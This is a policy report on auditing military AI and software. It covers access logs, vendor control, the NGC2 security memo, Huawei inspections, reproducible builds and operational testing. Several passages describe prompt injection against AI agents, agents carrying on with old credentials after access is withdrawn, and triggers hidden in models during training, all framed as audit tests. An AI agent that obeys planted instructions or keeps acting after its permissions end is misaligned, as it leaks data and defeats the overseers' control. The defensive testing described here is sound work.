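| Vendor administrators did all of them | The log omits these accounts, or the administrators can delete entries | Plant 100 more administrator actions and remove any right to delete |
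| They fall within a few minutes | A device lost its connection and discarded its backlog | Break the connection on purpose and see whether the backlog arrives |
| They took place in one application | That application never sends its records to the central log | Collect its local log and require a feed |
| They were all refused requests | The log keeps only successes | Change the setting, since failed attempts can give early warning of an intruder |
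| An AI agent did them | The entries exist under another name | Search by time and give the agent its own identity |
| The vendor's copy contains them | A filter or delay affects the buyer's copy | Compare again after a day, then arrange a direct feed |
| Nothing obvious | The log drops entries under load | Number the entries so that gaps show up |

If all six missed actions were among the 20 by vendor administrators, the log missed 30% of those and none of the other 180, so the overall figure of 97% would be badly misleading. A dishonest engineer who finds an unlogged route can use it every time, so a log that records almost everything careless clerks do might still never record what the engineer does.

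The buyer's copy of the log should go, within minutes if possible, to storage where the vendor cannot change or erase it. The auditor can test this by asking a vendor administrator to try deleting an entry. If the contract requires the vendor to log each access with a reason, as GSA's March draft does, the auditor can compare that record with the buyer's copy. The auditor can also check whether anyone reads the log by staging a bulk export at 3 a.m. and timing how long it takes for someone to call about it.

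### AI agents with a user's permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as opening files, running searches and sending messages. Developers often give the agent all the permissions of the person who started it, because this is the easiest way to build one. The system can then pass the 480-pair test perfectly and still be unsafe. For example, an officer may be allowed to read a target list and send email, and would know never to email the list to a stranger. An agent with the same two permissions may email it if a document it reads contains an instruction to do so. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. In the Anthropic case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed the general point that a model's errors become riskier when it acts with little or no human supervision.

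The auditor can plant a report containing a hidden instruction to copy a marker record to a location where the officer may write but the record is not allowed. A control outside the model should block the copy even if the model attempts it. The auditor needs to repeat the test because a model can resist an instruction many times and then follow it. If the model complies once in 50 attempts on average, 20 attempts have a 67% chance of missing it, and it takes about 150 to reduce that chance to 5%.

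The auditor should also withdraw the officer's access while the agent is partway through a job. The agent should stop, but a badly built one may carry on with a credential it obtained earlier. If the agent can start other agents, the auditor should test those the same way and check that none has more permissions than the officer gave the original. The log has to distinguish the officer's actions from the agent's, or investigators may blame the wrong one.

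The Army's ARGUS tool does part of this work. According to the U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum*, it runs more than 1,000 tests for prompt injection, bias and harmful content, and can block malicious inputs or outputs. That should screen out weak models, but a general set of tests probably won't show which folders a particular officer's agent can write to, so each programme still has to plant its own documents.

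The best remedy is to give the agent its own identity, with only the permissions the task needs and an expiry time. A person should approve anything that leaves the network or that nobody can undo. Asking for approval at every step would make this check less reliable, because busy people soon click "yes" without reading.

### The vendor's routes, and what happens without them

A vendor can affect a system without logging in to it. The update service can replace software, and a licence check can stop the system from starting. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can change its filters. A technician can bring an update on a disk, and the cloud host can suspend an account. Usage reports may also carry the buyer's data out of the system. For each route, the auditor asks who can use it, who has to agree, what record it leaves and whether the buyer can block it.

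Answers about who can change the system need to be checked with a demonstration. The auditor can ask the vendor to send a harmless update, such as a changed screen label, and see where it stops for approval. If the new label reaches an officer's screen before anyone in government has approved it, the vendor could probably send a new model without approval too.

The auditor disconnects the system, or preferably a full copy of it, from everything outside. Functions that depend on the vendor's servers fail at once. Others keep running until a licence or security certificate expires, so a system can pass a one-hour test even if it would stop working in its fifth week offline. The auditor should find the longest renewal period and keep the system disconnected for longer than that, or move the clock forward on the copy. Some functions will appear to work while using old data. A map that shows six-hour-old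 positions without a warning may be more dangerous than a blank screen. When the connection is restored, the auditor records what the system sends and receives.

A cloud-only service such as OpenAI's stops working when the buyer loses its connection to the cloud. A buyer can reasonably accept that risk for drafting documents if its staff have practised working without the service.

The buyer also needs its own off switch. During the audit, a named official should order a shutdown, and the auditor should time it and check that AI agents have stopped their unfinished jobs. If shutting down the model also takes down the operators' map, officials will be reluctant to use the switch.

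### The Army's memo on its battlefield network

The best-known public example of these faults is the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that combines radios, computers, data and applications so that commanders can follow a battle and give orders. In July 2025 the Army signed a prototype agreement worth $99.6 million over 11 months with a team led by the defence technology firm Anduril, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The deal was an other transaction agreement, and Anduril's partners included Palantir and Microsoft.

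Seven weeks later, on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure either. According to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system did not log what they did. In the worked example, all 390 forbidden pairs would have been open and the log would have contained none of the 200 planted actions.

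The network also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. Reviewers found 25 serious code vulnerabilities in one application, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain lasting, undetected access, and that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk". In the memo, Chiulli also blamed a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process", as Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

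Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that the team had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement and the memo could both be true, because software with no coding errors will still show everything to everybody if someone configures it that way.

The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, who was Chiulli's supervisor, presented the memo as evidence that the process worked. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that his office had helped the programme and the vendor sort through the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place". The word "immediately" in that headline slightly overstated the speed of the fixes. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (Reuters, 2025)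 reports that Garciga told the news agency the next day that the team had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks, but that one application still had vulnerabilities. The Army held its planned exercise with the prototype "without delay" on 15 September, ten days after the memo, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

Garciga has a fair point. An official inside the Army examined an early prototype, found basic faults and described them in a memo so bluntly that people had to respond. The official did this without the model weights or a new law. The memo is good evidence that an authorising official with real access can find faults that a vendor's demonstration doesn't show.

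The team had built a network for sensitive data without the ability to restrict or record access, and the review caught this only after soldiers had a date for using the network, so the case doesn't show that oversight was adequate. None of the public replies included a test result, so an outsider can't tell which faults the Army had fixed by 15 September and which risks somebody had accepted for the exercise. The public knows of the memo only because Breaking Defense obtained a copy. An auditor should ask for the dated list of fixes, the name of whoever accepted each remaining risk and the results of a fresh access test.

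The programme has since grown quickly. In December 2025 Congress was considering a defence bill that would withhold half of the development money until it had proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025). In March 2026 Anduril won a ten-year Army contract worth up to $20 billion. In June the Army made the company the lead for the network's common data layer, with Palantir as a partner, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. Lockheed Martin, which had tested a parallel version with another division, will now help to install Anduril's. A permission fault in a shared data layer affects every unit until the Army corrects it, although a single correction fixes it for all of them.

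Security looks much better in the 2026 accounts. The 4th Infantry Division's exercise in May included cyber and electromagnetic attacks modelled on real threats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). By July, the network had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports officials saying that each application undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it is added. Onebrief, one of the vendors, says in *Foundation for Modern Mission Command* that outside reviewers checked its scan results before the authorising official approved its planning software. Onebrief is advertising its own product, but it does describe the step that was missing in September 2025.

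Monitoring tools also detected odd behaviour in one application during recent tests and isolated the application while staff investigated, according to Axios. So the Army can now see at least some of what happens on the network. Vendors also redesigned the login because soldiers had been typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. Soldiers now log in once while other controls work in the background. The change is sensible, but an auditor should test what happens when somebody else picks up a soldier's unlocked tablet.

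About 10,000 soldiers took part in the main trial at Fort Irwin, California, that month. Equipment overheated and connections dropped fairly often, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), and Axios found some soldiers keeping whiteboard maps as a backup. The Army still declared the network ready to expand, starting with the headquarters of I Corps later in the year, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. It has asked for about $4 billion for 2027. Neither Axios nor DefenseScoop reports a test of whether the network now blocks users without the right clearance. The Army may well have run one, and Congress could reasonably ask to see the result before voting on the money.

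### Microsoft's escorts and the Swiss assessment

An account list can be accurate and still omit the people directing the work. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems that held sensitive unclassified data. The engineers had no direct access, so they told an American with a security clearance, known as a digital escort, what needed doing, and the escort entered the commands. Many escorts knew far less about the software than the engineers and could not reliably tell whether a command would repair the system or harm it.

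Microsoft said it had followed the government's rules and told the government about the escorts, but Pentagon officials seemed not to have understood what this meant. ProPublica later found that a security plan Microsoft had given the department mentioned escorted access but not that some of the engineers were in China. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the first report. In August 2025 Hegseth announced an outside audit of the arrangement, at Microsoft's expense, and a Pentagon investigation. ProPublica did not report that anyone had stolen data this way.

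An auditor with a complete list of who had access would have found cleared Americans using their own accounts. The log would have recorded every command under an escort's name. To find the engineers who supplied the commands, the auditor would have had to sit with an escort for an afternoon and ask where the commands came from. A test of the escorts is easy to design. On a copy of the system, the auditor slips a damaging command into a routine support request and sees whether the escort refuses to enter it.

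The Swiss army considered the risks of vendor access before buying anything. In December 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik described an internal assessment of Palantir's software that army staff had written a year earlier. According to Republik, the staff concluded that technical measures could not rule out access to Swiss data by the US authorities and that the army would depend on Palantir's specialists, so they advised looking at alternatives. Palantir disputes this account and says its customers control their own data. It also went to court in Zurich to make Republik publish a reply.

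The assessment is weaker evidence than the Army memo, because the Swiss army was judging a risk in a product it had not installed. Its finding that it "cannot rule out" the risk would also apply to most imported software. But the legal concern has a basis, since American courts can order an American company to hand over data in its control even when the data is stored abroad. A buyer can reduce this risk by running the software on its own computers, holding the encryption keys and confirming that no data leaves while the system is in use. Dependence on the vendor's specialists is harder to remove, but the buyer can measure it by sending them home for a month and counting the jobs its own staff can't do.

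### Could Anthropic alter or stop Claude?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought the question of vendor control to court. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in March 2026 that terms in the previous administration's AI contracts had alarmed him. By his account, the terms restricted the planning of operations that might lead to a strike, and a breach might stop the software partway through an operation.

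The California court's summary of the terms is less alarming. It found that by January 2026 the usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, although the policy had always included the two disputed bans. Because the policy bound the Pentagon only as a contract, a breach would not have stopped the software from working. Michael may have been thinking of earlier terms, or of a model that refuses a request because of its training. Either would be a legitimate worry, but an auditor would need the signed contract to check the terms and a set of operational questions to test the model for refusals.

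In March the government told the California court that Anthropic might "attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations if it felt someone was crossing its red lines, according to The News' *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*. Anthropic denied having such control, and the government later backed away from its claim of a back door. The court noted that the Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from the company before 2 March. If anyone tested whether Anthropic could reach the model, the result seems to have played little part in the Pentagon's case.

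The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, declined in April to block the second designation while the case went on, because the harm to Anthropic was mainly financial and judges should be slow to manage military AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks that the contract allowed, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that motive didn't matter.

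Much depends on the word "manipulate" in the statute. The majority read it as covering ways to "arrange, operate, or control" a product, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic objects that this reading would presumptively extend a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor. The objection has force at least on the engineering, since every developer shapes its model's behaviour through training.

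The designation remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the full court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

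A technical test could settle whether Anthropic can change or stop a model that is already on a classified network. The Pentagon would run it on a full copy of the installation:

1. Record digital fingerprints of the model files, filters and standing instructions, then compare them with the live system's at unannounced times.
2. Give Anthropic's engineers every credential they hold and a week to alter or stop the copy, while government staff watch the traffic.
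3. Let the partner's platform staff and the cloud host's administrators try the same thing.
4. Submit an update that has the vendor's valid signature but no government approval, and see whether the network rejects it.
5. Cut the outside connections and run the copy past its longest licence period.

If Anthropic's engineers fail, the company's claim about the deployed model is probably right, at least for that version and configuration. But a partner's administrator might quickly succeed where they fail. The Pentagon would then have a supply chain problem with the partner, which it has not blacklisted. The test needs repeating whenever someone changes the network.

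None of this would answer the majority's worry about design, because a restriction that Anthropic trained into the model before delivery would work without a connection. It also wouldn't measure the slower control that a vendor has when it stops sending new versions and engineers. Anthropic promised to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the Pentagon needed to change over and the company had permission to help. That offer was reassuring, but a buyer shouldn't have to rely on one. Toh and Mullins cite reports that the military struggled to remove Claude from critical systems. Before relying on any model, a programme office should replace it with another for a few days and find out which jobs stop.

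## Inspecting code, components and the build

Strict control over who can change a program does little good if the program arrived with a fault. An inspector can look for faults by reading the source code (the instructions that programmers write), checking a list of components, running automated scans and rebuilding the program from source. These methods suit most of a military AI system, because the data platform, the chat window and the filters are ordinary software, but they reveal much less about the model.

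### What each method finds

Source code is the best evidence of what the programmers told the computer to do. A reader can find an undocumented account, an outside address that receives data, or the line that decides whether a clerk may open an intelligence report. In an AI application, the code and its settings should also contain the model's standing instructions and the list of tools it may call. But nobody reads all of the code, because a million lines would take one person about three years at 200 lines an hour, a plausible pace for careful review. It makes sense to start with the login, the permission checks, the update mechanism and anything that sends data out. Even in those parts, a skilled saboteur can write a flaw that looks like an honest mistake.

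AI now writes some of this code too. Since September 2026, Pentagon rules have treated AI-generated code as "unverified input" and required a person to approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The developers remain accountable for the code. These are the right rules, though they give reviewers more to read.

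A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions. Most programs consist largely of other people's components, many of which are free. When a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging component, became public in December 2021, organisations with good lists could look up which of their programs used it, while others had to search. The list is useful only if somebody keeps comparing it with newly discovered flaws, as the U.S. Army's *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024) directs the Army's own offices to do.

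A bill of materials does not show how the program uses a component, and it gives little information about the code the vendor wrote itself. The vendor usually compiles the list, so the auditor should run a tool that recognises components in the finished program and ask about any missing from the list. The auditor should also ask which standard the list follows, because the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency replaced the 2021 guidance on minimum contents in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*).

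Automated scanners search code for patterns of known mistakes, or feed a running program malformed input to see whether it crashes. They are fast enough to use on every update, but they also flag many harmless lines that a person has to sort through. Three applications on the Army's NGC2 network each had more than 200 findings that still needed review. Scanners are poor at spotting a program that runs without errors but does something it shouldn't, such as NGC2 giving every user access to all its data.

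### Proving that the running program came from the source

Computers usually run a binary, a file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from source code. If the vendor made the binary from different source code than the inspector read, the inspector has reviewed the wrong program. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had inserted code into a SolarWinds network-management product while the company was building it. The resulting update carried a genuine SolarWinds signature, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. Reading the company's stored source code would not have revealed the addition.

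Three techniques together can close this gap. A cryptographic fingerprint is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Auditors also record fingerprints in a sealed room. A digital signature uses a secret key to show that the vendor approved a file with that exact fingerprint. A reproducible build produces the same file, byte for byte, whenever anyone runs it on the same source with the same tools.

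Suppose inspectors have reviewed the source code of a headquarters' map application. They build it on their own computer, a second team does the same elsewhere, and they compare fingerprints, shortened here to six characters:

| File | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| The inspectors' build of the reviewed source | 7c1e90 |
| The second team's build of the same source | 7c1e90 |
| The vendor's delivery, with a valid signature | b2046d |
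| The copy running at the headquarters | b2046d |

The headquarters is running exactly what the vendor delivered, and the signature is genuine, so a check of signatures alone would pass. But the delivered program doesn't match the source that the inspectors read. Such a mismatch usually has an ordinary cause, such as a compiler writing the time or a folder name into the file, or two versions of a compiler arranging the same instructions differently.

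The inspectors therefore get the vendor's exact compiler and settings, set the clock to a fixed time and build again. This time 411 of the application's 412 files match. The remaining file contains a function that sends crash reports to the vendor. An engineer had added it just before release and forgotten to include it in the source code for the inspectors, who had been about to certify that the application sends nothing out.

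A match shows only that the source and the program correspond, so any flaw in the source would be in both. The two teams should also obtain their compilers separately, because a tampered compiler could add the same hidden code to both builds. Most of the work comes at the start, when the vendor must tidy up its build process. After that, a computer can repeat the comparison for every update with little human effort.

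### Ten years of inspecting Huawei

The best precedent for long-term inspection is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Britain in 2010 to examine the Chinese company's telephone network equipment. Huawei paid for it. The building belongs to an indirect subsidiary of Huawei, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). The staff held British security clearances and could examine Huawei's source code on site.

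In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by setting up an oversight board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Accountants audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

The HCSEC Oversight Board initially concluded, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*, that the centre had met its duty to provide assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". It reached the same conclusion for the following year in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).

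The conclusion changed in 2018, when the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance" for 2017–18, even though the centre had done all the technical work required of it. One reason was the problem in the worked example. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product in the country, so that inspectors could match the installed binary with one built from the source code they held. Commsrisk, a website on telecoms risk, explained that the networks might be running different software from the software the centre had examined. Capacity Media reported that the inspectors also found Huawei had too little control over other companies' security-critical components, some of which would lose long-term support in 2020.

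In 2019 the board still gave limited assurance and reported further significant faults in Huawei's engineering. According to BetaNews, the products as delivered still lacked "end-to-end integrity", and the board had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its planned repairs. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the board did not blame the defects on Chinese state interference.

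The 2020 report found that the centre's skills had improved, and the accountants Ernst & Young had no major concern about its independence, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. But assurance was still limited because the board kept finding worrying practices in Huawei's software development. That July, the government told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions, which would force Huawei to replace chips and design tools that the British inspectors knew.

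The inspection seems to have worked. In 2018 the board attributed its concerns to "the proper functioning" of the inspection arrangements, and I see no reason to doubt it.

The clean verdicts of 2016 and 2017 may partly reflect how much the centre had not yet checked. A buyer whose auditor finds nothing wrong in the first year should ask how much of the system the auditor has covered. The centre could also report faults but had no power to improve Huawei's programming, so the next release came from the same development process.

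The published Huawei defects were engineering failures, and an American platform company with an untidy build process would cause the same trouble. So although the Pentagon has more reason to trust American vendors than Britain had to trust Huawei, the difference in bargaining power matters more. Huawei badly wanted to sell in Britain and paid for an inspection centre, which a leading AI developer may refuse to do. The centre's staff also had years to learn one company's products, while the Pentagon has eight companies on its classified list and wants new models within 30 days. It would do better to inspect one or two shared platforms thoroughly than to promise to inspect everything this way.

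### A bill of materials for a model

The Huawei centre's methods carry over to the software around a model almost unchanged. The model needs its own bill of materials, and a useful one would look something like this:

| Entry | What the vendor should list | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer, exact version, fingerprint of the weights | Compare fingerprints with the running file |
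| Training data | Main sources, dates, licences and exclusions | Read the developer's records and question the staff who kept them |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) | Data, aim and date of each round, and who carried it out | Run the same tests on the versions before and after |
| Conversion | Any compression or change of file format | Repeat the conversion and compare fingerprints |
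| Instructions and filters | Full text and version | Compare with the live system |
| Tools | Every program and database the model may call, with its permissions | Compare with network records, then try to make the model call something else |

A buyer could tell from the first entry whether a test of "Claude" covered the commercial model or the government one. Conversion is easy to forget, but hosts often compress a model's weights to run it on fewer chips, which changes the fingerprint and can change some answers. The auditor should test the compressed version, since that is the one officers use.

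Training data is the hardest entry to verify. An inspector could in principle retrain the model and compare the result, as with a reproducible build, but training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and the developer seldom hands over the data. Even without tampering, two runs on the same data would usually produce different weights, because chips working in parallel add numbers in varying orders and the rounding differences accumulate.

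The inspector also can't read a model's weights the way they would read code. Someone who reads a line of code that denies clerks access to informants' reports knows that the program will refuse every clerk whose request reaches that line. A model has no equivalent line because it computes each answer from a vast number of weights, and the same weight may contribute to answers about bridges, recipes and French grammar. Comparing two versions doesn't help much either. When a programmer changes a rule, a comparison tool shows the changed line, but after fine-tuning it may show only that nearly every weight has changed slightly. A planted behaviour would be just as hard to find in the weights, so the inspector has to run the model.

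Fingerprints are still useful because they show whether the model in use is the one that passed the tests. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the buyer can't take the fingerprint itself. Some newer chips can produce a signed record of the software they loaded, and a contract could require one. Otherwise the buyer must rely on the vendor's word and on repeating a fixed set of questions to the model, which can catch large changes.

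### Software Fast Track and the rules in force

Software Fast Track is the Pentagon's plan for checking suppliers' software more quickly. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, launched it with a memo on 24 April 2025 that gave her office 90 days to write a framework, according to the Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025). She objected that an authorisation to operate describes software at one moment, although every patch changes the software. DevX reported that vendors would supply a bill of materials and that an outside assessor would rate them on 12 risk factors, from cybersecurity to financial health. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that AI would replace the older approval processes.

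Officials promised to draft the framework by the end of July 2025, according to MeriTalk, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it. It did publish the *SWFT RFI Combined Summary*, an analysis of 420 responses from industry. Ninety per cent of companies said they would provide a bill of materials, but only 68% of those (about 61% of the total) were clearly talking about their own software. A third of respondents had only internal audits of their software security.

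The respondents recommended that outside assessors check each bill of materials against the finished program and have no conflict of interest with the supplier. Some AI companies complained that the government's standard for secure software development was not designed for their products. The officials who compiled the summary suspected this might be only a perception. Their suspicion is reasonable for the software around a model, and the US standards institute issued a supplement for generative AI in 2024.

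GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* describes outside assessment as one of three pillars the Pentagon has codified. The summary includes a disclaimer that it does not dictate what the plan will contain, so a vendor's promise to comply with Software Fast Track means little until somebody produces the requirements.

The binding rules are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September. It covers commercial products and cloud services as well as custom code. All software on Pentagon networks must have machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how the vendor built it and how secure it is. The list of components, called a bill of materials, must include third-party components and the components inside them. Officials choosing a third-party component must consider whether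 it has digital signatures and supports reproducible builds, but the instruction doesn't require either feature.

Outside assessment remains weaker. The instruction calls for periodic independent tests by the government but does not require an outside assessor or mention Software Fast Track. In an earlier memo on commercial products, *DoD Commercial-Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Information and Communications Technology Supply Chain Risk Management* (2025), the Department of Defense promised only to "advocate for voluntary, independent assessments". More may follow, since Arrington's successor, Kirsten Davies, said in June 2026 that changes to the authorisation process were due later that year, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Signals More Enterprise Tech Deals Following $9.7B Dell Agreement*.

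An auditor should know about several gaps in the September instruction:

- It exempts software developed with research or prototype money until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. Whether an exercise with real soldiers counts as operational use is open to argument.
- Its definition of a bill of materials allows omissions if the list states where they are.
- Authorising officials are to accept standard evidence from other offices to avoid repeating assessments. This saves time, but one inaccurate list can spread through many programmes.
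- It requires a record of the AI models and significant datasets that developers used "to generate or test software". That falls short of a bill of materials for a model inside the product, so a buyer who wants one should write it into the contract.

### How much open weights help

In a commentary for Federal News Network, Roslyn Layton presents open-weight models as a safeguard against military tools that nobody in government fully understands. She adds that the ability to compare and replace vendors gives the Pentagon bargaining power. The second claim is easier to accept, because a buyer that holds the weights can move a tested version to another host and confirm by fingerprint that it has not changed.

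Open weights also improve testing. The buyer can run test questions on its own machines without the developer seeing them. Outside researchers can examine the same weights, so the military may learn of a fault in its own copy from researchers at a university. But an enemy can also download the weights and rehearse attacks on them in private.

I would not go as far as Layton on understanding.

Published weights don't show what data the developer used, what it filtered out or who had access during training. They also don't reliably show which model they were built from. Layton herself warns that Chinese open models are spreading because they are cheap and easy to customise, and a vendor could fine-tune one and sell it under a new name. Its fingerprint would no longer match the original's, although a close comparison of the two sets of weights might still show the link. A military buyer should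 require the vendor to name the base model and treat a false answer as a breach of contract.

The buyer should also check the download. Some older formats for model weights can carry code that runs when someone opens the file, so the buyer should insist on a format that holds only numbers and scan any software that comes with the weights.

A few developers publish more than the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, also releases the training data and code for its OLMo models. Being able to search that data for suspicious documents is a real advance, but an inspector still can't use those documents to predict how the model will answer a particular question.

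If the developer of a closed model lets a cleared auditor examine the weights in a sealed room, the auditor can run most of the tests that open weights allow, but only for as long as the contract permits. Even open weights do not give an auditor access to the closed data platform that supplies the model's records.

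## Testing performance before fielding and after each update

Nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will recommend, so the buyer has to test the system by asking it questions and checking the answers. The buyer should choose the task, data, operator and weather conditions for the test. The vendor has usually given a demonstration by then, which is a good way to learn what the product is for, but the vendor made those choices itself.

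### The task and the costly errors

A test needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "Supports mobility planning" is too vague to test, so the claim for the bridge tool would be better stated as "Given a place and a vehicle weight, the system lists every bridge within thirty kilometres that can carry that weight tonight, and no others, within two minutes." The headquarters then decides which errors do the most harm. Omitting a usable bridge sends the column down a longer road, while including a collapsed one may leave it stuck at a river under fire. The tester should count these errors separately, because a single accuracy score treats them as equal. A vendor can also pick a demonstration task in which the more harmful error can't occur.

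Tools that search images need two scores: recall, the share of real targets the system finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are right. Precision depends on how common the targets are, so a demonstration can mislead even if every number in it is true. Suppose a system finds 95% of missile launchers and raises a false alarm on 2% of the images without one. If half the images in the demonstration show a launcher, about 98% of the alarms are right. But a drone unit might collect 100,000 images, only 100 of which show a launcher. The system would find 95 of those and raise 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real.

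The buyer should also measure how well its staff do the job without the tool. According to GAO, Veterans Affairs retired a program that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, because it didn't improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost.

### Cases the vendor has never seen

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI. Developers and testers share some of the test data, but the testers keep a separate set that has no examples in common with the rest and that developers may not see. This set must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and contain kinds of examples that the training data lacked. White House memorandum M-25-22 has a similar rule for other federal AI.

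The manual does not apply to generative AI, but states that it will be updated when test procedures for it mature. It therefore does not cover the language models on GenAI.mil, although keeping test questions from the vendor makes just as much sense for them.

The best test cases come from the unit's own work. For the bridge tool, these would be questions that officers typed during exercises, including misspellings, and surveys with the usual gaps. Some should concern bridges that changed after the developer gathered its training data, so that the model can't have memorised the answer. Two engineers should write the correct answers independently. If they disagree on 5% of the cases, the difference between scores of 96% and 98% means very little.

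Vendors' examples tend to resemble their training data. GAO found that FEMA officials expected their storm-damage model to be less accurate on images from regions it had not been trained on. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods from AI research don't suit Pentagon programmes, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. Government testers often can't check the training data when a result looks odd, as a laboratory can with its own.

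### The whole system, with its operators

The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that a model's technical measures may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. One reason is that performance also depends on how people use the model. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system ran largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

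Suppose a model gets 8 answers in 100 wrong. Four errors reach the commander if officers catch half of them, and seven do if tired officers catch only one, but the model scores 92% either way. To measure the difference, the tester gives ordinary officers some tasks with the tool and some without, and plants wrong answers among the right ones. The manual likewise requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The Department of Defense covers the earlier stage of testing in a separate guide, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

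In a demonstration, the person at the keyboard often works for the vendor and knows which phrasing gets a good answer. The officers in a test should have only the training their unit will get, and should use the field network with its dropped connections.

### Terrain, sensors, workload and deception

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles. It had been trained on images from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. When the Air Force gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence.

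A test plan should therefore vary the conditions deliberately, an approach called design of experiments. Three terrains, three sensors, two levels of workload, and the presence or absence of decoys make 36 combinations. Testing them all may cost too much, but nine well-chosen combinations include every pair of conditions, such as forest with infrared or town with decoys. These nine could still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together. The operational test office, DOT&E, supports this approach in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

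Enemy deception needs a different kind of test. The tester should give a separate team time, money and a copy of the system if possible, and tell it to make the system fail with paint, netting, inflatable vehicles or false documents. Even if 500 of its tricks fail and one works, the failure rate isn't one in 501, since an enemy who finds that trick will use it every time. (A trigger that somebody hid in the model during training is harder still to find by this method.)

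### How many cases are enough

The buyer should write down the pass mark, the number of cases and the method of scoring before anyone sees a result. Otherwise the vendor can repeat the test until the system passes. A system with a 20% chance of passing by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

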